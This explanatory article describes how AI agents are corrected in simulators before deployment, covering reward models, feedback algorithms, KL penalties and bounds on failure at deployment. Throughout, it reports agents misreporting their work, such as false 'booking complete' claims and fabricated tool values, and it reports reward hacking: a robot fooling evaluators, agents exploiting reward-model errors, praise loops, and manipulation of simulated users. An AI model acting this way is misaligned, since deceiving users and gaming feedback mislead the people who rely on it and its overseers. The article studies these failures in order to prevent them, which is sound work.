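# Correcting AI Agents in a Simulator Before Deployment

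## What it means to correct an agent in a simulator

An AI agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as calling software tools or moving a robot arm. Developers usually shape an agent's behaviour with records of what people prefer, and then release it. Between these two steps, some developers place the agent in a simulator, an artificial setting that imitates the one it will work in. A user in the simulator, either a person or a program playing one, corrects the agent's mistakes and encourages what it does well. The simulator contains no real customers or money, so the agent's mistakes should harm nobody.

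The procedure has three stages. The agent first trains on preference data, which records which of two or more outputs people judged better. It then works through whole tasks in the simulator and gets feedback as it goes. A correction is feedback that an action was wrong, often with a description or demonstration of what the agent should have done instead. Encouragement is positive feedback, such as praise, a thumbs up or a positive reward. The last stage is deployment, when the agent is used in the real setting and actions such as cancelling a ticket have lasting effects.

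"Correcting an agent in a simulator" describes a procedure rather than naming an established method. The procedure draws on lines of research that developed separately: learning from human preferences, training robots and game players in simulation and, more recently, training language-model agents against simulated users. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) traces the recent work through systems such as SWEET-RL, which trains a collaborative agent against a simulated human, and UserRL, which trains tool-using agents across a suite of user-centred environments. *TellOnce* (2026) uses correction in the everyday sense. Each of its simulated users has a private profile of preferences, and the agent sees only the feedback that the user sends in ordinary language.

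The order of the stages varies too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a pipeline for an office assistant in which automatic checks supply the reward, within a closed environment of synthetic mail, files and calendar entries. Human correction comes afterwards, when more than 1,000 internal users try the agent for two weeks and send thumbs up, thumbs down and written comments. Evidence on whether the whole procedure works comes only from studies of its parts.

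### Policy, reward and reward model

Feedback changes the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy is held in the agent's trained weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the settings in which such agents train, treats the situation as everything the agent has observed, done and received as reward so far. When the agent runs on a language model, an action is mostly text, such as a message to the customer or a call to a tool. A correction makes some actions more likely and others less likely, both in the situation where the user gave it and, to an extent that nobody chose, in similar situations. It doesn't leave a written rule that anyone could look up later.

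The reward is a numerical score for an agent's behaviour, which training increases using one of several update rules. In a video game, the reward can be the score on the screen. But nobody can write a formula for treating a customer honestly, and paying people to score every action would cost far too much. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to score behaviour in place of human raters.

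Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, builds it up from a simple assumption. Every item has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge who compares A with B picks A with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as exp(r), where the score r can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives:

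P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The formula gives 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and about 88% when it is higher by 2. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, and a reward of 4 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of the alternatives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

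To fit the reward model, developers penalise it on each comparison by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the judge chose. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the total penalty small. Christiano and colleagues applied the formula to clips of behaviour one or two seconds long, adding up the reward over every step of each clip and comparing the totals. To allow for mistakes, they also assumed that the judge answers at random one time in ten, which caps the predicted probability at 95%, however wide the gap.

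### A booking that never happened

Suppose an agent that books travel sends a request to its booking tool, gets an error back, and tells the customer that the flight is booked. In a live service, the customer may not find out until they get to the airport. In the simulator, the user can see the error as well as the agent's message, and corrects the agent by telling it that there is no booking and that it should have said so. When the tool fails again on a later run, the agent reports the failure and offers another flight, and the user praises it.

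Agents sometimes claim to have done things they haven't done. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. Models from eight families failed 393 of 1,797 airline runs. In 45% of those failures, the agent's closing message reported an action, such as changing a reservation or issuing a refund, that had not happened, which Advani calls false success. In another 38%, the agent said that it could not finish the task, which Advani calls honest failure.

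The user also has to notice the error, and a simulated user may not. Advani also had language models read the runs and judge whether the agent had completed the task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, because the agent's confident closing messages swayed them. A simulated user with the same weakness would believe the agent's false report and not correct it. False success was much rarer, at 3% of failures, in telecom tasks where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system, but Advani wants more settings of that kind before attributing the difference to the check.

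An agent may also find it easier to report a tool failure honestly when the tool returns an explicit error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that never returned a usable value. When the tool's reply carried an explicit error, the model, under a prompt typical of deployed assistants, gave no dishonest answers. When the reply had the status "ok" but "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, 45% of the answers were dishonest, meaning that the model either presented a value the reply could not support or gave a false reason for withholding one. So if a simulator's booking tool always returns an explicit error when it fails, the user might find little to correct, and failures such as an "ok" with no reservation number might appear only in the real system.

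### Simulators and sandboxes

A simulator imitates a real setting, while a sandbox is a computing environment closed off so that the agent's actions have no effect outside it. Writers often conflate the two. *CM2* (2026), for instance, describes ToolEmu, a system that exposes risky behaviour by having a language model imitate the tools, as a simulated sandbox. But a setting can have either property without the other. A sealed computer with an empty disk contains the agent but doesn't imitate an office. A realistic imitation of an airline doesn't contain the agent if the agent also has the password to someone's working email account.

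*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a false claim that reached a real system because nothing contained it. An agent told a user that a flight booking was complete without having verified the confirmation, and it created two events in a real Google Calendar, with a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed". A stray calendar entry does little harm, but the same agent could have done more with access to a payment system.

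Simulators differ in what produces the response to the agent's actions. In the most familiar kind, programmers code the rules of a game or the physics of a body by hand, as in the Atari games and the MuJoCo physics engine that Christiano and colleagues used.

When nobody can write down the rules, a model can learn them from recordings of what followed each action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) surveys models that do this in text, predicting the web page, terminal output or tool reply that an action will produce. In structured text environments, these models predict a single step correctly about 99% of the time. If errors were independent, about four in ten runs would still contain at least one by the fiftieth step.

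A general-purpose language model can also simulate the tools or the user without special training. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) used one to generate the tools' replies and error messages and to judge whether the agent had succeeded, so an airline agent could train without a booking system. In *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026), a language model also sets the tasks and simulates the user. *MIMESIS* (2026) combines role-play with learning by training a user simulator on human conversations, then freezing it and using it to train the agent.

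Replay puts the new agent in the old agent's place in recorded conversations. The customer's words are real, but they stay the same whatever the new agent says, so replay is better suited to forecasting the agent's behaviour than to correcting it.

Developers can also give the agent a sealed computer with real software. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) combines this with simulated tools, whose responses come from fixed rules or a language model. Python or JavaScript code actually runs and returns realistic errors, so that the agent learns to recover from them.

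### Why developers want the extra step

The case for a simulator starts with the fact that no fixed collection of preference data can cover every situation an agent's own actions might lead to. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates preference data with a question about how to answer a professor's email on a late assignment, where a polite reply is preferred to a curt one. The judge compares two answers to a single question. Booking a trip, however, may take dozens of steps, and the agent may meet an error at the twelfth only because of what it did at the eleventh. Few preference records compare two whole bookings that went wrong in that way.

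If an agent learns by trial and error on the job instead of in a simulator, it must sometimes take real actions whose results it cannot foresee. Researchers call this exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that such an action loses some points in an Atari game but can make a robot helicopter fly into the ground. Engineers can program the helicopter to climb whenever it gets too low. Rules like this work when engineers can list the possible disasters in advance, which they probably cannot do for an agent that runs a power grid.

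Amodei and colleagues suggested "simulated exploration" as one remedy, in which an agent learns about dangers in a simulator and then acts more cautiously in the real world. They wrote that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed learning the reward itself from a user. The user gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, a reward model learns from that feedback, and the agent learns from the reward model, all at the same time. The proposal assumes that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. That seems fair for travel, because a customer who could not operate a reservation system can still tell whether a ticket exists.

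Leike and colleagues also argue that a user who stays involved throughout can spot a loophole in the reward model when the agent finds it and correct the scoring. In earlier experiments, agents learned to exploit the reward model's errors when it no longer received new judgements. The researchers acknowledge that simulation had sheltered their field from unacceptable outcomes, because they could always stop the program and start again. A personal assistant at work, however, can send an email that it should never have written.

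More recent work also gives practical reasons for using a simulator. Training in real settings is expensive and raises privacy problems, and as Li, Jin and colleagues note, nobody can reproduce a real situation exactly to try again. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a paper on assistants that act unasked, adds that badly timed actions quickly erode users' trust, just when developers most need those users' feedback.

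Whether the step works depends partly on whether the feedback teaches the agent what the user meant. An agent praised for reporting the failed booking could learn any of several lessons: report every failure, report only the failures that the user can already see, or apologise whenever the word "error" appears. Early experiments gave reasons for both hope and worry. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated body that learned a backflip from about 900 human judgements, and did it more gracefully than one trained on a reward formula that had taken the researchers two hours to write. It also describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which the evaluators mistook for a grasp.

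A faulty simulator can mislead in the same way even when no human is involved. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a simulated airline run that earned full reward although the agent never made the booking. The simulated customer told the agent to go ahead and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn in which to book. The task's written criteria required only that the agent leave an older reservation alone.

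The lesson may also not hold outside the simulator. The real booking system will fail in ways the simulated one never did, and the real customer will not be able to see the error. The agent may have learned to be candid only with users who could already see what had gone wrong.

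## How corrections and praise change the agent

The form of a user's feedback partly determines whether an agent learns to report every failed booking or only those the user can see. A user's complaint that there is no booking can reach the agent as a score of −1, a rewritten reply, a preference for another run, a thumbs down or the sentence itself. Each form changes the agent through a different calculation, and some of these calculations don't account for how people give praise.

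### A score after each action

The simplest feedback is a number after each action, such as +1 for praise and −1 for a correction. TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", learns to predict this number. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a version in which the program moves its prediction part of the way towards the user's number, then takes the action with the highest predicted number. If the user gives no feedback, the program leaves its predictions unchanged, because the user may have stopped watching.

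Suppose the booking tool has returned an error, and the program predicts +0.4 for telling the customer that the flight is booked and +0.1 for reporting the failure. The agent makes the false claim, and the user gives it −1. The prediction was 1.4 too high, so adjusting it by half the error lowers it to −0.3. Reporting the failure now has the higher prediction, so the agent will report it next time.

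A TAMER agent chooses each action using only the next feedback score it expects from the user. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive user has already considered an action's consequences before judging it, so the agent doesn't need to. The method learned quickly in simple games. In *TAMER* (2008), Knox and Stone report a Tetris agent that cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each trained an agent to play a bowling video game, and after 15 minutes of feedback every agent matched or beat its trainer's score.

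TAMER assumes that the user's number depends only on the action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. Each person watched the dog behave badly, passably or well for two rounds, and in the third it always took the passable route. On average, people praised its first step in that round only when it improved on the behaviour they had already seen. On a scale from −50 to 50, the step earned an average of +9.8 from people who had seen bad behaviour, −18.3 from those who had seen passable behaviour and −10.8 from those who had seen good behaviour.

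MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), which treats the number as a judgement of an action's advantage, meaning the value of taking that action minus the average value of what the agent would currently do. Suppose a false claim is worth 0 to the user, an evasive "your request is being processed" is worth 4, and an honest report is worth 10. While the agent nearly always makes false claims, the evasive reply has an advantage of about 4 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always reports honestly, the same reply has an advantage of about −6. The advantage of the honest report shrinks from 10 to nearly zero, so a user who stops praising it still values it just as much.

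The COACH update moves the agent's weights in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, multiplied by the feedback, so negative feedback reverses the direction. For example, an agent might have one adjustable score for each of two replies, with a reply's probability equal to the exponential of its score divided by the sum of both exponentials. One reply makes a false claim, and the agent chooses it 70% of the time. If the agent gives that reply and the user gives feedback of −1, an update with a step size of 1 lowers that reply's score by 0.3 and raises the other's by 0.3.

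| | False claim | Honest report |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 30% |
| After one correction | 56% | 44% |
| After a second correction | 35% | 65% |

If the agent had instead reported honestly and earned +1, the probability of an honest report would have risen from 30% to 63% in one update. The rule divides by the probability of the action, so feedback on a rare action has a larger effect, which compensates for the user having fewer chances to give it. Developers of language models update in the same direction, but they take far smaller steps and average them over many runs.

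TAMER and COACH can respond to the same praise in opposite ways. MacGlashan and colleagues used bursts of praise to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. Under TAMER, praising it once for staying made it drive off. The single reward was weaker than the bursts the program had learned to predict, so the predicted reward for staying fell below the one for driving. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

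### A replacement action

Ruling out one of two possible replies leaves only one, but a language-model agent has countless replies to choose from. Suppose it makes the false claim 70% of the time, gives the evasive reply 25% of the time and reports honestly 5% of the time. The table compares the effect of one update using a score of −1 for a false claim with that of one update using an honest report the user supplies as a replacement, both at the same step size as before.

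| | False claim | Evasive reply | Honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| After a score of −1 | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| After a replacement | 52% | 29% | 19% |

The −1 lowers the probability of the false claim by 12 percentage points, but 11 of those points go to the evasive reply, because the update favours the reply the agent was already next most likely to give. The user can also correct the evasive reply, but only after the agent gives it. A replacement directly raises the probability of the right reply, even if the agent would almost never have tried it.

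The situations in which the user supplies replacements also matter. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. An expert first does the task, and the agent trains to copy the expert. The agent then does the task itself, and the expert records what they would have done in every situation it reaches. The program adds these records to the earlier ones, retrains the agent on all of them and repeats the cycle. After the last round, it keeps the version that did best on validation data. In the early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions, so that the agent's mistakes don't fill the data with situations a better agent would never meet.

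An expert travel agent never tells a customer that a failed booking went through, so the expert's records contain no misled customer asking to add a suitcase to one. An agent that has only copied the expert has no example to follow in this situation, and one error can lead to others, at a rate that Ross and colleagues bound mathematically. With DAgger, the agent gets into this situation itself, and the expert writes the missing reply, telling the customer that the earlier message was wrong and there is no booking to add a suitcase to. Collecting such replies in real conversations would mean misleading customers first, which is a strong argument for using a simulator.

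DAgger needs a person who can do the task, not only judge it, and who will supply the right action at every step of the agent's bad runs. It takes less effort to say only which direction an action should change. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) builds on a 2015 method that is also called COACH, here short for "COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans". The user signals +1 or −1 for more or less of something, such as steering, and the program shifts the action that way. It also learns to predict the advice, and makes larger changes where the user has repeatedly given the same advice. This suits quantities such as speed or price, but a false claim and an honest report don't differ in any obvious quantity that the user could ask for more or less of.

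### Verdicts on whole runs

A user can also watch two complete runs and choose the better one. A simulator makes this easy because it can start the same booking twice with the same tool error. Suppose the reward model scores both runs at 0, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If the user picks the honest run, the prediction was 50 percentage points short, and training raises that run's score and lowers the other's in proportion to this shortfall. Once the honest run's score is 2 higher, the formula gives it an 88% chance, so the shortfall is only 12 points and another similar comparison changes the scores much less. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and directly adjusts the agent's probabilities of producing the two runs.

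A comparison between two runs doesn't show which of a run's dozen steps decided the preference. If the honest run also happened to offer a cheaper fare, the reward model may learn to reward the cheaper fare instead of the honesty. Separating the two takes many comparisons in which the accidental differences between runs vary.

Most users of a deployed product never see two runs, but they may click a thumbs up or a thumbs down on one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, devised a way to learn from such clicks. They named it Kahneman–Tversky Optimization after the psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The program first calculates how much more likely a run has become since training began:

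r = log(probability now / probability under the starting policy)

If the probability of the false claim has fallen from 70% to 56%, r is −0.22. The program then subtracts a baseline, z, which estimates how far the policy has drifted overall, and passes the result through an S-shaped curve. A thumbs up pushes r up and a thumbs down pushes it down. The push is strongest near the baseline and fades towards zero at both ends of the curve.

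KTO therefore almost ignores praise for a run that the policy has already moved far from, whether that praise was a mistaken click or an unusual but correct judgement. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as useful protection against mistaken clicks, though they acknowledge that it can also discard difficult examples that the model needs.

KTO, which trains on single verdicts, matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters when each preference pair was split into one good and one bad example. For one model with 7 billion parameters, it still beat DPO with 90% of the good examples removed and the rest given more weight. These tests used single answers, often with GPT-4 as the judge, so they don't show how well one click can correct a long run with many tool calls. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

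### A comment in words

A user who comments "There is no booking, and you should have told me" is telling the agent both that its reply was wrong and what it should have done, but a developer still has to convert the comment into something the agent can learn from. One option is to have a language model rewrite the bad reply to follow the comment, then train the agent on the rewritten reply as on any other replacement action. How well this works depends on how well the rewriting model understands what the user wanted.

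The comment can also improve the reward model. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert and gave each sample it reviewed a detailed critique and a score. Training directly on the expert's scores took up to about 100,000 samples. Ye and Benton then tried to match the resulting improvement with far fewer critiques by training a cheaper grader to imitate the expert.

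Graders trained on the expert's complete critiques recovered about 80% of the improvement in story writing with up to 20 times fewer expert samples, and all of it with 3 times fewer. In experiment planning, they recovered all of the improvement with 10 times fewer. Graders trained on the expert's scores alone were much less robust, and the story writer soon learned to get higher grades from them without writing stories the expert rated higher. When Ye and Benton condensed the critiques into a written marking guide, they needed up to 50 times fewer samples but recovered only about 35% of the improvement, and later revisions of the guide barely helped. Since the expert was a language model, these reductions may not hold for the shorter, vaguer comments people tend to write.

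Finally, a developer can store the comment as a rule, such as "if the booking tool returns an error, tell the customer", in instructions that the agent reads before every task. This leaves the weights unchanged. The rule applies from the next run onwards, and anyone can read or delete it, but it works only if the agent follows it. Ye and Benton tested a similar method, repeatedly rewriting the task instructions based on the critiques. It recovered none of the improvement in story writing and 25% of it in experiment planning. Stored rules may do better for corrections like the booking example, which are easier to write as instructions than what makes fiction good.

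### What each form costs the user

| Feedback | What the user must do | What the agent gets | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after each action | Watch the whole run and react at once | A judgement of each step | What to do instead |
| Replacement action | Know how to do the task | The right action in that situation | How far the lesson extends |
| Comparison of two runs | Watch both runs | Which run was better | Which step mattered, and whether either run was good |
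| Thumbs up or down | Click once | Whether the run was acceptable | Which step mattered, and what to do instead |
| Comment in words | Write a sentence | Often the fault, the reason and the remedy | What the words meant, and how far they apply |

Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference. A thumbs up or down carries at most one bit, as does a choice between two runs. Picking the right reply from 100 equally likely ones carries 6.6 bits. A sentence can carry even more, but only if the program that converts it keeps its content instead of reducing it to a single score.

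None of these forms determines how broadly the agent should apply a lesson. A replacement for one failed flight booking doesn't show whether the agent should handle a failed hotel booking the same way. A comment can state the scope ("always tell me when a tool fails"), which may be its main advantage for an agent that will later face failures that weren't in the simulator.

### Staying close to the starting policy

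With enough repetition, any of these updates can carry the agent a long way from the policy that preference training gave it. Developers usually set a penalty against this. In the standard form, which Ethayarajh and colleagues set out, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the agent's replies, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the agent favours replies that the starting policy seldom gave. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises the whole expression gives each reply a probability proportional to

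starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the agent initially makes the false claim 70% of the time and gives the honest report just under 30% of the time. One time in 10,000, it sends a long, soothing message that never mentions the booking. The reward model has learned from corrections to score the false claim 0 and the honest report 1, but it mistakenly scores the soothing message 3.

| β | False claim | Honest report | Soothing message |
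|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 70% | 30% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 68% | 32% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 46% | 54% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 75% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |

If the penalty is too strong, the user's corrections barely change the agent's behavior, and at β = 10 it still makes the false claim two times in three. If the penalty is too weak, the agent learns to exploit the reward model's mistake, and a very rare reply becomes its usual one. No single value of β is always correct, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

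A weak restraint can damage the agent's writing as well as its choice of reply. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention that an agent pursuing only reward can stop writing grammatically. In one of Ye and Benton's runs, the stories became extremely long and switched languages. Ye and Benton also found this kind of decline difficult to reverse, so in their experiments with marking guides they regularly had the expert score a small sample and stopped training when the scores fell.

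The penalty also doesn't distinguish good departures from bad ones. In the example, the honest report benefited from starting at 30%. If it had started at one in 10,000, like the soothing message, every setting of β would have favoured the soothing message over it. So the penalty works best when preference training has already made the right behaviour fairly common and the corrections only need to make it usual. The penalty is also an average over the situations in training, so it doesn't directly limit how much the agent's behaviour changes in situations the simulator never produces.

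### When praise prolongs the task

Praise can teach an agent not to finish its task if the agent treats praise as a quantity to add up. Agents that plan ahead usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a discount for every step of delay. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it is one step away and 0.81 if it is two steps away.

Suppose a booking takes four steps: choose a flight, hold the fare, enter the passenger's name and pay. The user gives 1 for each. An agent that goes straight through collects

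1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44

and the run ends, along with the praise. The agent could instead choose a flight for a praise of 1, drop it for no reaction, choose it again, and carry on like this for ever:

1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

The user meant each praise as a sign to keep going. An agent that maximises total praise does better by never paying.

The user can remove the incentive, but only with feedback that people wouldn't naturally give. With these numbers, finishing becomes the best choice at every stage only if the penalty for each backward step exceeds 0.71 or the praise for paying is worth more than 4.7 ordinary praises. With a discount of 0.99, the praise threshold rises to almost 50. With no discounting, no finite amount of praise for paying is enough.

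In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone examined how often people create such loops. In earlier experiments with Tetris and a simulated car, 45 of 46 trainers had given more praise than punishment overall, including some whose agents played terribly. Knox and Stone took reward models built from the 19 car trainers' feedback and had new agents maximise them. Without discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 did. The failing agents collected more predicted praise than the successful ones.

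Those people had trained an agent that looked only at immediate praise, and they might have acted differently with one that planned ahead. So Knox and Stone ran another experiment, in which people taught a simulated robot to navigate a small maze. The robot learned from their feedback using one of five discount factors, which set how much it weighed future feedback. Of the 42 people, 35 gave more praise than punishment over at least one loop of moves that the robot could repeat. Even among those who punished more than they praised overall, half did this.

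People seem to use praise to convey information. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. The feedback of 36 out of 39 people contained a loop that a praise-seeking dog could exploit, although 35 of them said that a dog would happily take two scoldings in exchange for four praises. In a later experiment, 180 people trained dogs run by one of six learning programs. They could teach the whole task to the two programs that treated feedback as a signal of which actions were correct, but to none of the four that maximised reward. Simulated teachers that gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished wrong moves succeeded with all six, so every program was capable of learning the task.

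Trainers do eventually cut back on praise. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues had a dog walk round the loop after two faultless days, and 24 of 37 people still gave it net praise. When Ho and colleagues extended the faultless period to seven days in 2019, the average feedback for the loop was no longer clearly above zero, though people still praised the individual correct steps. An agent that exploits the praise from the start would never complete seven faultless days.

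One remedy is to shorten the agent's horizon by lowering its discount factor. At 0.5, finishing the booking is worth 1.88 and looping is worth 1.33, and the two are equal at about 0.82. TAMER uses a discount factor of zero, and in the maze experiment the agents that considered only immediate praise succeeded most often. However, the user has to guide such an agent through every step, because it learns which steps to take rather than what goal to reach.

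Knox and Stone made a longer horizon work, at least in the small maze, by returning the robot to the start whenever it reached the goal, so that finishing led to more praise instead of ending it. In the booking example, going straight on to the next customer earns praise of 1 at every step, which is worth 10 at a discount of 0.9, much more than the loop is worth. With this change, agents trained at a discount of 0.99 did as well as the short-sighted ones and learned more about the goal. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route, 9 of 19 successfully trained agents found another way, while no agent with a discount below 0.9 did. But the method relied on recalculating the value of every square many times a second. Performance dropped sharply when the agent concentrated on nearby squares, as it would have to in any large task.

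The other remedy is to read praise as evidence about what the user wants. Suppose an agent starts out thinking the user is equally likely to want failures reported or to want reassurance, and assumes that people praise 90% of wanted replies and 10% of unwanted ones. If the user praises one report of a failure, the probability that they want failures reported rises to 90%, and a second praised report raises it to 99%. Further praise barely changes the estimate, and the agent has no total of praise to increase by delaying. COACH also avoids the loop, because it uses each judgement to adjust the policy and never adds up future praise.

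To interpret praise this way, an agent needs a correct picture of how the user gives it. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed their algorithms around the fact that trainers follow different strategies, and that silence from some trainers is a signal. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the original tests of policy shaping, one such method, used a simulated trainer instead of people. If a simulated user praises every correct step, an agent may learn to treat silence as disapproval, even though real customers are silent most of the time.

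A reward model can also give the agent an incentive to stall again, even if no user praises individual steps. The model predicts which clip a user will prefer from the difference in reward between them, so when the clips are the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the prediction. Training on such comparisons therefore can't determine that constant. But if the agent can decide when a run ends, a positive constant rewards delay and a negative one rewards giving up early. Rating the whole run once avoids this problem, but it still rewards whatever pleased the user, which has included manipulation in some experiments with simulated users.

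## What theory can prove about deployment

Suppose that after correction, the agent reports every failed booking in the simulator. A developer can use that record to calculate a limit on how often the agent will fail in real use, but only if they also know how closely the simulator matches reality.

### A limit on real failures

A common measure of the mismatch is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two settings give to the same event. If a real booking tool fails 3% of the time, a simulated one fails 1% of the time, and they otherwise behave alike, the distance is 0.02. Let ε be the largest such distance between the simulator's response and the real one, over every situation and action. For an agent whose runs last at most T steps,

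P(failure in deployment) ≤ P(failure in simulator) + Tε

To see why, imagine the agent doing the same task in both settings at once. As long as the two runs have the same history, the agent has the same probability of each action, so it can take the same action in both. The two settings then respond, and a distance of ε means that their responses can be paired so that they differ with probability at most ε. The runs therefore separate at any given step with probability at most ε, and somewhere in T steps with probability at most Tε. If they never separate, they end the same way, so the real run can fail only if the simulated run fails or the two runs separate. Adding those two probabilities gives the bound.

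This argument assumes that the agent stops learning once it is deployed, that it gets the same mix of tasks in the simulator and in deployment, and that whether it fails in a run depends only on what happens during that run.

The bound is closely related to the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. The lemma compares the total reward one policy collects in two settings. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) prove it in two parts, first from the distance between whole runs and then from the errors at each step. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, runs that separate early can differ in all the rewards that follow, so the gap in total reward can reach εT(T − 1)/2. A failed booking counts once however early it goes wrong, so the bound on failures grows only with T.

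Adding ε for every step overcounts, because runs that have already separated can't separate again. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) show that each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap between the two settings, which replaces Tε with 1 − (1 − ε)^T. For 50 steps and an ε of 0.002, the bound on the gap is 9.5 percentage points instead of 10. For an ε of 0.05, it is 92 points instead of a meaningless 250.

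Lobel and Parr also construct a pair of settings that differ by the full amount the bound allows, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. In a booking version, the real tool has a 0.2% chance at each of 50 steps of replying "ok" with no reservation number. The simulated tool never does this, and the agent always takes "ok" to mean that the flight is booked. The agent never fails in the simulator but fails in 9.5% of real runs.

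### How much clean tests can show

The failure rate in the simulator has to come from testing. If an agent fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This drops to 5% when np is about 3, so after n clean runs a tester can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 clean runs. Ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

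The table adds the simulation gap for runs of 50 steps.

| Clean, fresh runs | Limit in the simulator | Limit in deployment, ε = 0.002 | Limit in deployment, ε = 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10.01% | 0.11% |

With the larger ε, increasing the number of runs from 3,000 to 30,000 barely changes the limit. Thirty clean runs in the real system, with a person checking each one before it took effect, would give roughly the same 10% limit without a simulator. The simulated tests can't exclude a failure rate of one in ten, but this doesn't mean that the agent will fail that often.

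To lower the limit, a developer has to reduce ε, which takes real data. If the request alone determines the tool's reply, the developer can send logged real requests to the simulated tool and compare its replies with the logged ones. By the rule of three, 1,500 requests without a mismatch put the average mismatch below 0.002. Getting it below 0.00002 takes 150,000 requests. Even then, the logged requests came from earlier users of the tool, and the corrected agent may send different ones.

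The rule of three holds only for fresh runs, which played no part in shaping the agent. An agent could memorise the right replies to 3,000 simulated bookings and still make a false claim in every new one. It would pass if tested again on the same 3,000. Real agents don't memorise so crudely, but if a developer corrects an agent until it passes a set of runs, it will have a clean record on those runs whatever it has learned. Kaur similarly requires a pass to be evidence of more than "having learned to pass".

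Test runs lose their value as evidence more slowly when a developer uses them only to choose between finished versions than when the developer corrects the agent on them. A version that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such versions on separate sets of runs, the chance that at least one passes every run is 64%. If the developer chose the 20 versions before testing, allowing for all of them only raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. There is no such simple adjustment once the developer reads the failures and corrects the agent on them.

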